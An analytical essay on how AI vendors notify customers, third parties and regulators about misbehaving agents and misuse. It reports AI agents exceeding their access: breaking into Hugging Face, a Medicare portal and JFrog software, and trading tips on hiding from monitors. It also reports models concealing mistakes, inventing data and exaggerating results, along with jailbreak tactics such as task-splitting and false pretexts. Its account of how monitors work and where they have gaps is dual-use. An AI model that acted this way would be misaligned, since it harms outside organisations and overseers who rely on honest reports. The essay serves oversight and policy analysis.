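OpenAI sent at least one notice about a failed attempt. Its agents tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. OpenAI notified the institute even though the material the agents downloaded appears to have been public. Notices about failed attempts are easier to justify when the vendor's own model was the attacker, because the vendor has a record of what the model tried and the recipient learns about a source of attacks that the vendor can stop. A vendor that blocks thousands of hostile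 logins a day has much less to tell its customers about each one.

These notices come from a search of about 50 petabytes of records, which OpenAI is working back through month by month. The search uses some 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day. AI systems narrow the results in three passes before human investigators look at individual cases. Zahn reports that a month into the search, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion but expected to send more notices, some about events months in the past. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* adds that the company expected the whole review to take months.

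OpenAI has sent more notices than it has published cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because some of the published cases never involved an outside organisation. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected organisations when that is needed to protect them, and lets them decide whether to go public. This is fair to the victims, but it means that a business whose payroll provider or data host received a notice will find out only if the provider passes it on.

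OpenAI's own users were among those affected in at least one group of cases. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in a 25 September update that research agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. The data included user images, which OpenAI had removed from hosting sites. Because OpenAI trains models for its own purposes, it would probably be the controller of these images, as with the data in the Mixpanel breach, and the notice clause in its customer addendum would probably not cover them.

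### The two lags compared

Three of the cases have dates precise enough to measure. The table lists two notices for the Hugging Face intrusion, because Hugging Face warned its users and OpenAI separately warned Hugging Face. It also includes a less prominent case from late June, when agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program OpenAI used to supply software to its test machines. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory and has other users to protect.

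| Notice | Event | Discovery by the sender | Notice | Publication | Detection lag | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face to its users | 11 July | 13–15 July | 16 July | 16 July | 2–4 days | 1–3 days |
| OpenAI to Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI to JFrog | 26 June | 5 July | 6 July | By 26 August | 9 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI to Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |

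In every row, detection probably took at least as long as notification, and for OpenAI it took much longer. OpenAI told Hugging Face and JFrog within a day of the discovery shown, which would have met any deadline in the previous section's contracts. Its notification was poor only in the Medicare case.

One reason may be that the first two recipients were easy to reach and had an obvious use for the information. Software companies have long-established routines for reporting flaws to one another, and Hugging Face was already dealing with an emergency. Services Australia did not know about the breach, which was almost two months old when OpenAI found it. Nothing seemed urgent, although others could still exploit the vulnerability.

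The figures depend on what counts as discovery, so a vendor can look more prompt by choosing a later date. The JFrog row uses 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken control of the program. If the 27 June alert counts as discovery instead, detection took one day and notification took nine.

The German wiki case is too poorly dated for the table, but it supports the same conclusion. Researchers found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a small public wiki, using it to exchange tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. According to Fortune (2026), the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and the activity stopped abruptly after visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* recounts that OpenAI has confirmed its role, and that Reuters reported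 the company's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing. If the Reuters report is right, the delay in this case came after OpenAI had discovered the incident.

### OpenAI's deadlines for publication

OpenAI had promised a disclosure framework after the wiki case, and it announced one on 16 September, together with six new cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review and place on one of three tracks:

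- cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days;
- cases that need a larger investigation, which have no fixed limit and will generally be complex ones involving third parties.

If reviewers decide that OpenAI should not disclose a case, employees who disagree can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends. It may also delay details for security or legal reasons, or to give an affected company time to fix a flaw.

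These targets cover disclosure to the public, not notice to customers or to the organisation whose systems an agent entered. They are also voluntary. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards existed.

Six business days are eight to ten calendar days, and 12 are 16 to 18. The length of the period depends on which track reviewers choose, so the period can hardly begin before they choose one. This looks like a determination clock, which would not count the time a case spends waiting for review.

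The Medicare breach shows why public deadlines cannot replace private ones. It involved a third party, so it would probably have gone on the track with no limit. If OpenAI had instead put it on the 12-day track on 12 August, when the security team had documented it, publication would have been due on 28 August, thirteen days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The agency would have learned of the vulnerability in its portal from a blog post, at the same time as potential attackers. OpenAI is therefore right to allow more time before publishing cases that involve outsiders. But in those cases somebody outside also needs to hear quickly, and the framework sets no time limit for telling them. A private notice within a few days would warn the affected party, and publication could wait until that party has fixed the problem.

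The escalation rule may do more than the deadlines to speed up disclosure. In May and June, employees saw signs of trouble, but these either did not reach the people who could have acted on them or did not persuade them. A right to take concerns to someone above the reviewer addresses that failure if employees use it.

### Making vendors look

A deadline that runs from awareness would have helped only a little in these cases, because it does not shorten the time taken to detect an incident. A 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, but the agency would still have gone 54 days without knowing that an agent had been inside its portal. The same deadline would have changed nothing for Hugging Face, because OpenAI took one day to notify it.

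A notice deadline that starts when a vendor becomes aware of an incident can give the vendor a reason not to look for incidents. A company that searches 50 petabytes of old records will find some and have to notify customers about them, which it could have avoided by not searching.

A contract or a law could require the vendor to monitor its models, and OpenAI's evidence suggests that this would help. Before July, OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the hacking tests. It has since calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from this incident. But even a much weaker monitor could have shortened the eight-day lag.

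In June, the staff who investigated an alert let the test continue. OpenAI has since tightened its rule. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A customer could ask for a similar commitment covering agents that run on the vendor's systems and can reach the customer's data.

The other remedy is constructive knowledge, the standard in US health law under which the clock starts when a diligent organisation would have discovered the breach. A vendor then cannot extend its deadline by leaving its records unread. But it is hard to decide what diligence required, and the parties would argue about it long after the event. In the Medicare case, at least three deadlines are defensible. If a careful developer would have monitored its agents live, a 72-hour deadline would have run from 19 June to 22 June. If the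 duty to search arose only once OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked an outside company, it would have run from 20 July to 23 July. If a search of that size reasonably takes until mid-August, the deadline would have been 15 August.

A monitoring duty is easier to apply because a customer can ask in advance which activity the vendor monitors and who responds to alerts. Constructive knowledge is still useful as a fallback when a vendor agreed to monitor but did not. Both require resources, as OpenAI's search shows, but checking activity as it happens should require fewer than reconstructing a year of it afterwards.

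Outsiders can also shorten the detection lag. Hugging Face had detected the break-in by 15 July, at least four days before OpenAI's alert, and the wiki's moderators were deleting agents' pages in June. About half of the accounts on the wiki had names that referred to OpenAI. With a well-publicised, staffed address for reports of misbehaving agents, OpenAI might have learned of the wiki case sooner.

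### What a customer could have done with earlier notice

The July intrusion did not expose OpenAI customers' data, so earlier notice from OpenAI would not have protected it. Customers that also had Hugging Face accounts could have replaced their access tokens sooner, but they depended mainly on Hugging Face for that warning, and it told them within five days of the break-in.

Information about how the models behaved would have been more useful. GPT-5.6 Sol was not the main model involved, but agents running on it broke into a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. With it, a business that had built agents on Sol could have limited their internet access, removed stored credentials from their reach and searched its logs for uploads to public websites. It could also have told the agents to stop and report when a task looked impossible, since OpenAI found that impossible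 tasks were a major cause of the July behaviour.

OpenAI reasonably answers that the agents in the test ran without the safeguards that protect its products, and that the ChatGPT system prompt and surrounding software can make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but a business that builds its own agent usually writes its own instructions and connects its own tools, so it cannot assume the same reduction without testing for it.

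It is harder to say when such a notice should have gone out. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff thought that the problem did not justify stopping a test, and they had seen the behaviour only in research runs that customers could not use. Most businesses would have been puzzled by a message about agents leaving each other notes during research runs. By 20 July the facts were clear enough to act on, and OpenAI published them a day later. In this case, a duty to notify customers directly would have gained them very little time, although it would have reached businesses that do not follow OpenAI's blog.

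One of the six incidents that OpenAI published on 16 September is the stronger case for customer notice. During Sol's training, models tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid mismatches between versions of a source. A hospital supplier that used Sol to summarise patient records would want to know this at once, so that its staff could check a sample of summaries against the originals. No intruder was involved and no personal data leaked, so neither OpenAI's addendum nor Anthropic's would require notice of such a finding.

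## How customers learn of misuse and misbehaving agents

A customer whose own agent misbehaves can hear about it much sooner than Services Australia did. OpenAI automatically monitors some customers' agents and can send an alert about a single request. When a person misuses a model, the vendor's staff often have to investigate first, and people outside the company may not hear about it for days or weeks.

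### An alert about one request

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system that checks whether an agent has understood its instructions in situations where a mistake would matter, such as transferring sensitive data, reading it, or making destructive changes. Suppose the hospital supplier's note-drafting agent opens records from another ward. The process then has four steps:

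1. The monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, which means that the agent does not wait for approval before it acts.
2. If the monitor finds a possible problem, it can block the conversation. The supplier's software then receives an error instead of the model's next answer, or partway through one.
3. OpenAI sends an alert to a web address that the supplier has chosen, an arrangement called a webhook. The alert contains an identification number and no description of the problem.
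4. The supplier's software uses that number, together with an authorised key, to retrieve the details.

These alerts give few details. According to OpenAI's *Safety*, their technical reference, they include the model, the request and response ID numbers, and one of four categories: unintended data transfer, unintended data access, unintended destructive activity, or "other". The supplier has to match the ID numbers to its own logs to learn which patients' records the agent opened.

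OpenAI warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a conversation does not undo what the agent has already done. One field in the alert records whether OpenAI registered a block, but a value of "true" does not confirm that the agent stopped. OpenAI advises customers to send no further actions for that conversation, avoid automatic retries, keep the relevant records, and have a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

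The alert also has a field for a reason, but it holds only a standard description based on the category, so it adds almost nothing. The field can be empty, as it is for customers with zero data retention, meaning OpenAI does not keep their prompts and answers. A supplier that handles patient notes has good grounds to choose that arrangement, but would then get less help in understanding an alert. OpenAI generates a fuller explanation for some of these customers, but it is available only temporarily, so the supplier's software should retrieve it at once.

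Not every request gets this treatment. Customers' software reaches OpenAI's models through an API, a programming interface, and OpenAI offers more than one.

| Type of request | Monitored | Automatic stop possible |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes | No, but the customer can receive an alert |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

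The features in the first row all preserve the context of a conversation, so OpenAI can recognise a later request as part of the same conversation and block it. OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes narrower coverage. It mentions only Astra models and lists only the requests in the first row as monitored. If the help page is right, customers in the second row have no monitoring, so they should check with OpenAI before relying on it.

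Customers also have to set up the alerts themselves, separately for each API project. For staff who use ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, only the owner of the company's workspace can set up alerts. A supplier in the second row that never set up a webhook would receive neither an error nor an alert, even if the monitor had detected the problem.

### Why the threshold can be low

OpenAI treats a flag only as a reason to review the agent's work. The monitor can flag legitimate activity and miss real problems. If a vendor emailed thousands of businesses on evidence this weak, customers would soon start ignoring its emails.

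The alerts avoid this because each one goes to a single project and points to a single request, so nobody at OpenAI has to draft a notice or work out which customers to include. The recipient also knows what the agent was meant to do, which OpenAI can only infer, and can often resolve the alert by checking one set of logs. For example, a ward transfer might explain why the agent opened those records, and the supplier or the hospital could check that in minutes.

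Stopping an agent by mistake does more harm than sending a false alert, so a vendor should need stronger evidence to stop an agent than to send an alert about it. A customer generally cannot resume an API conversation that OpenAI has stopped, and a mistake could leave a long task half done. In ChatGPT and Codex, though, OpenAI sometimes lets the user read the findings and continue. Customers can learn how many of their alerts are false by keeping count for a few weeks. A supplier that finds nearly all of them false will be tempted to stop checking them.

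The documentation sets no deadline for sending an alert. OpenAI's *Webhook Events* says the message is sent when an "approved" safety alert is available, so some check apparently takes place between the flag and the alert. A customer that needs to know within an hour would have to negotiate that deadline.

An alert can also affect when the supplier's own deadlines start. EU regulators expect an organisation to investigate a first alarm at once, so a supplier whose alert arrives on Friday evening at a server that nobody checks until Monday may find it hard to argue that its deadline runs only from Monday.

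A customer cannot learn from these alerts that a model has a general defect. If a new model version began deleting many customers' files, each customer might treat its one alert as a local mistake, and OpenAI would have to send a different kind of notice to explain the pattern.

### When a person breaks the rules

The vendor and the customer both want to fix an agent that misreads its instructions. Misuse, by contrast, is deliberate, and it may come from an end user of the customer's product, someone who stole the customer's key, or the customer itself.

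OpenAI's main tool for tracing misuse to end users is the safety identifier, a code that the customer attaches to each request to show which user it came from. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating the code by hashing the user's name or email address, which scrambles it so that OpenAI can't read it. If OpenAI issues a warning about a code or deactivates it, the customer can receive a webhook and retrieve a short record with the code, the type of notice and sometimes a reason. The customer can then look up which user the code belongs to.

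Identifiers are optional, but without them one clinician's odd requests could stop note drafting across the hospital. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which describes safeguards introduced with GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. If the organisation uses identifiers, OpenAI can block a single user instead, although it currently cannot unblock that user later. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* applies a similar rule to suspected hacking. Everyone at an organisation without identifiers may temporarily lose access, while at one that uses them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

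The seven-day limit in the GPT-5 rule applies to the customer's time to solve the problem, not to the time OpenAI takes to notice the misuse or send the email.

A supplier that reaches a model through an intermediary could lose its access because of a stranger's misuse if the intermediary drops the codes that identify end users. Vercel runs a gateway that forwards its customers' requests to several AI vendors. Its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how to send the codes through the gateway so that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta can isolate one end user.

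OpenAI's clearest promise to notify customers concerns child sexual abuse material. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company says it notifies developers whose users try to generate or upload such material. The developer gets a chance to ban the user, and OpenAI bans developers that fail to fix a persistent pattern. OpenAI gives no deadline for the notice.

Anthropic's commercial terms contain no comparable promise. They let Anthropic send communications by email, show them on the customer's dashboard or post them on its website, so a customer that watches only one of these channels could miss some.

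For exposed keys, however, Anthropic acts before any misuse has occurred. According to Anthropic's *API key best practices*, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, scans public code for Claude keys and reports any it finds to Anthropic. Anthropic then automatically deactivates the key and emails the affected user. The threshold for this notice is very low, since a near miss is enough. The notice works for much the same reasons as the misalignment alerts, because each key has one owner, who can simply create another. But the scan covers only public code on GitHub, and thieves search in many other places.

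### Anthropic's espionage report

Vendors make larger cases of misuse public in threat reports, which they write after an investigation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude carried out 80–90% of the hands-on work. The attackers had persuaded it that they worked for legitimate security firms, and had divided the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless.

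Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it found them, worked with the authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate". It published its account on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign.

The targets were affected third parties, and Anthropic gives no date for any individual notice. An organisation notified on the first day could have done much more than one notified on the tenth. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a weakness and break in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database.

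Anthropic had a good reason not to rush its notices. Claude often exaggerated its results and occasionally made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic's records of the attacks therefore included break-ins that had never happened, and a notice that repeated them could have sent a company looking for a theft that had not occurred. But even a tentative warning would have been useful, because the company could have checked whether anyone had logged in with a particular password, probably faster than Anthropic could.

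The report was published too late to help an organisation stop this attack, so it was useful mainly for recognising similar ones. A post under OpenAI's public disclosure targets would also be too late for an organisation that needed to stop an attack.

### Stolen keys

The November report mentions no business customer whose account the attackers had taken over, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several. The later report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates its release to 10 September.

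In one case, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys while breaking into companies. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they broke into. In another case, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist's software searched public containers (packaged software that anyone can download) for exposed keys and rotated among the keys so that the traffic blended with the owners' normal use.

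A third attacker tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several vendors' models, then used the keys to continue attacking that company and others. The attacker later tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days.

Anthropic stresses that the thieves took all these keys from customers' systems, not its own. Its 48-hour breach clause would therefore probably not apply, but the keys' owners needed to know quickly. The ShinyHunters affiliates found keys during wider intrusions. A company that learns its key is being misused should ask what else the thief took from the same place, since the misuse may be its first evidence of a break-in.

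A notice deadline would have helped little if Anthropic took most of those weeks to detect the misuse. An owner may have had a better chance of spotting it, since the owner knows how many requests its own software should make.

If the vendor doesn't warn it, the owner of a stolen key may first learn of the theft when it loses its account. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a business says it used its account only for three small demonstrations on its website. It suspects that someone stole its key, and says its appeal was rejected. The post gives only one side and the suspicion may be mistaken, but the cases in Anthropic's report make it plausible. The email announcing a deactivation can also fail to arrive, and OpenAI has instructions for customers who lost access without receiving one.

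### Reasons to wait

Early notice helps an innocent customer cancel a key or remove a dishonest user, but the vendor may not know whether the customer is innocent.

Some customers in Anthropic's report were themselves responsible for the misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud became visible only when Anthropic looked at the whole operation. If Anthropic had written to the studio at the first suspicious sign, it would have warned the people running the fraud.

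In another case, in May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts connected with a platform that gave virologists and other researchers in unsupported countries covert access to AI models. The operator returned within days and then changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. An earlier warning would have given the operator more time to prepare, but once the ban took effect, it already knew it had been detected. The risk of tipping someone off is therefore a reason to delay notice until the ban, but a poor reason to withhold it afterwards.

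The argument for silence is even weaker when a key has been stolen. Once the vendor deactivates the key, the thief will notice, so keeping the news from the owner protects nothing. Silence helps the vendor only if it leaves the key active to watch the thief. That may occasionally be justified, but meanwhile the owner pays for the thief's requests and other organisations remain under attack.

Two further objections apply even when the customer is honest. A notice that includes prompts could expose what an end user wrote, perhaps about an illness, to an employer or software company that had no need to see it. Notifying the customer could also disrupt a police investigation. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house that passes the reports to the police. OpenAI's policy is also to notify the developer, whom it expects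 to ban the user. If the developer does so before the police act, the user may destroy evidence.

### Delay, limited content and a separate contact

A vendor could respond to these objections by delaying the notice. One possible model is Anthropic's duty to tell a customer about legal demands for the customer's confidential information, which applies "except where expressly prohibited". A misuse clause could likewise require prompt notice unless the law forbids it or the police ask for a delay. That delay would end on a set date unless the police renewed their request. The vendor could still block the key or the user immediately, so only the explanation would be delayed.

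The vendor can also leave out details the customer doesn't need. The owner of a stolen key needs to know which key it was, when it was misused, what kind of misuse it was and whether the key still works, none of which requires the text of a prompt. OpenAI takes a similar approach with families. Under *Our commitment to community safety*, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may hear about signs of acute distress, but they receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe and cannot read the conversations.

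Short notices also give attackers less information. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick, to see which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. The lab then used the tricks that worked in a larger campaign. If a notice identified exactly which requests had aroused suspicion, an attacker could skip some of this testing.

But a notice can be too short. In another forum post, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer complains of being warned for ordinary software work. The reply to their appeal did not identify the prompt or the rule, so they were unsure what to avoid. OpenAI may have had reasons to withhold the prompt, but naming the rule seems less likely to do harm, because a real attacker usually knows which rule they are breaking.

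A separate contact for notices helps when the suspect works for the customer. If the suspect manages the account, a notice sent to the account's email address would go to them. OpenAI lets customers route notices about end users to their own investigation teams, which helps, but whoever controls those settings could redirect the notices. The contract could instead name a security or legal officer outside the team that uses the model, and require a second person to approve any change of contact.

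Contacting someone else at the dating-app studio would not have helped, because the business itself was the fraud. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and gave details to Apple, Google and other AI companies, which could act against the apps without the studio's cooperation. Most business customers are not frauds, and a vendor that treats them all as suspects will fail to warn those whose keys were stolen. A fairer rule would be to notify the customer by default and let the vendor withhold a notice only after recording specific evidence against the customer or a request from the police.

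## What EU and US state laws make developers report

The alerts and contracts described so far leave out many incidents, and AI laws mostly do not fill that gap for business customers. The EU's AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report serious incidents to governments, but they give customers no general right to be told about incidents at their vendor. The laws still affect customers because they influence what a frontier vendor records and how quickly it investigates. Some customers in Europe will also have reporting duties.

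### The Code of Practice and its four deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match the most advanced ones and whose harmful effects could spread across the EU market. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and in some cases to national authorities.

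The deadlines in days come from the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), not the article itself. The code is a set of commitments that vendors can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A vendor that does not sign may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code has four deadlines for a first report, which depend on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

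| First report due within | Result of the model's involvement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | An agent destroys the control software of a regional power network |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | An agent breaks into another company's servers |
| 10 days | A person's death | A patient dies after a model leaves an allergy out of a clinical note |
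| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | A wrong dose in a note seriously injures a patient |

Developers have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, so the deadlines don't seem to reflect severity alone. One explanation is that an attack or a power network failure can spread before the authorities hear about it, which makes early notice more useful. It may also take longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death.

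The period starts when the vendor becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The vendor does not need proof that the model caused the harm, because the Code also requires a report when the vendor suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". But a vendor can know about an incident for some time before the period starts. OpenAI knew of the Hugging Face intrusion by 17 July but did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, so a five-day period would have ended on 25 July.

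The intrusion fits the five-day tier fairly well, because the Code explicitly mentions cyberattacks. But the Commission could not have fined OpenAI for a late report at the time. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the attack.

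These tiers have little in common with the breach clauses in the vendors' data processing addenda. In the hospital example, the model played no part in the theft of patient notes, so the Code would probably not require a report, but the addenda would require the vendor to notify the customer. If the intruder had taken the model weights and no personal data, the vendor would have to report to the AI Office within five days but would not have to notify the customer.

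It is unclear whether developers must report a theft of model weights that causes no further damage. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or serious harm to property, and the Code's glossary says the Act's definitions take priority if the two conflict. A vendor could therefore argue that such a theft is not yet a serious incident. That argument would look weak from a vendor that had signed the Code, which lists weight theft as reportable.

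### What goes into a report

The first report must include:

- the start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimates;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the material available on the model's part in the incident;
- what the vendor has done or plans to do;
- anything it recommends that the authorities do.

The vendor can report two further items later. The first is a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The second is any pattern in the vendor's monitoring that could reasonably be connected with the incident, including data on near misses.

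act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, points out that providers have to report only what they know, but must record what is missing. Updates are then due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. If OpenAI had sent a first report on the Hugging Face intrusion on 25 July, its first update would have been due by 22 August. The Code counts an incident as resolved once the vendor has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the wider risk. The vendor therefore has some control over when the final report falls due, but it has to keep sending updates in the meantime.

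Under the Code, a near miss does not by itself require an incident report. Suppose doctors caught and corrected forty wrong doses in notes before another wrong dose injured a patient. If the vendor's monitoring had detected the forty earlier errors, they would belong in the report on the injury, but the AI Office might not learn of them until a later update.

Even then, developers could leave out some early warnings, because the Code calls for patterns from "post-market monitoring", which begins when a model goes on sale. OpenAI's June alerts came from internal tests, and the July intrusion involved an unreleased prototype.

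Near misses can also reach the AI Office through the safety report that vendors must submit for each covered model. A vendor must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and the Code gives near misses as an example of such grounds. The near miss can involve the vendor's own model or a similar one, so a near miss at one company could oblige another to revise its report. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" to prepare the update, which must reach the AI Office within five business days of its approval. This process is too slow for a warning, but it suits a gradual change in how risky a model appears.

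### Customers that must notify their providers

For high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or assessing creditworthiness, the AI Act requires the customer to notify the vendor. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

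The provider here is the company that supplies the finished system, which is often not the company that trained the model. Suppose the hospital screens job applicants with its supplier's software, and the software rejects people because of a disability. The hospital would have to inform the supplier, and the supplier would have to report to the national authority. Neither would have to tell the AI company whose model the software uses, even if the fault lay in the model and affected other suppliers' customers too. The Code of Practice partly makes up for this, because its signatories commit to making it easier for customers, users and others to report serious incidents to them.

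Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident within 15 days, within 10 days for a death, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A vendor that builds a high-risk system on its own model will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

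These periods start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This may mean that a supplier's deadline can run from when its customer learns of the incident. A hospital that waited five days before reporting the biased software would then leave the supplier only ten days to report. The words may instead apply only when the deployer reports in the provider's place, for instance because it cannot reach the provider. A supplier can reduce the risk of losing time by writing the 24-hour limit into its own contracts.

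*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus proposal on GDPR deadlines, which is still pending. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 26 is in Section 3, so deployers do not yet have to inform providers.

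Article 73 probably has little practical force before December 2027. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, do not apply yet. Until they do, a provider can reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. There is some support for this view in the new regulation's explanation of the changes for machinery, which groups Article 73 with the high-risk requirements so that they take effect together in August 2028.

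Even then, the high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that keeps the same hiring software for years may never have to report under Article 26.

### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it applies to a handful of frontier developers and not to the businesses that use their models. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as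 the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for a report. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. The definition has four categories:

- access to a model's weights without permission, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
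- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Because the states use the same definition, New York's shorter deadline will make developers report incidents sooner but won't add new kinds of incident. The EU and state rules differ most on stolen weights. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice would have five days to tell the AI Office about a theft. It would have to tell California only if the theft led to injury, death or catastrophic damage, and the state would probably already know about it by then.

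### Why the Hugging Face intrusion may not have counted

Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the Hugging Face intrusion and concluded that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report it. The intrusion caused no physical injury and limited financial loss, which rules out the three categories that depend on harm. The remaining category is deception, and each of its conditions is open to argument.

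OpenAI's agents got past restrictions that the company had placed on them and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. That may be deception, or the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. "Deception" is also hard to apply to a model if the term depends on what the model intended.

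The exception for tests probably does not rule out reporting. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.

They consider the catastrophic-risk condition the hardest to meet. An agent that can break into a company without human help is more dangerous than one that cannot, but most improvements in AI capability also make AI more dangerous. The intrusion was also far from an event that kills or injures more than 50 people.

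Because a developer must report only if all three conditions are met, it could think each one more likely than not to apply and still conclude that it probably had no duty to report. For example, if a lawyer put the chance of meeting each condition at 60%, and the three were independent, the chance that the developer had to report would be about 22%.

OpenAI's later disclosures do not make the definition much easier to apply. In the German wiki case, agents exchanged tips on hiding from human monitors, which looks more like deception than anything the public knew about the Hugging Face intrusion in July. But edits to a small wiki are even further from a catastrophe than that intrusion was, so the case may fit the definition's deception condition better and its catastrophe condition worse.

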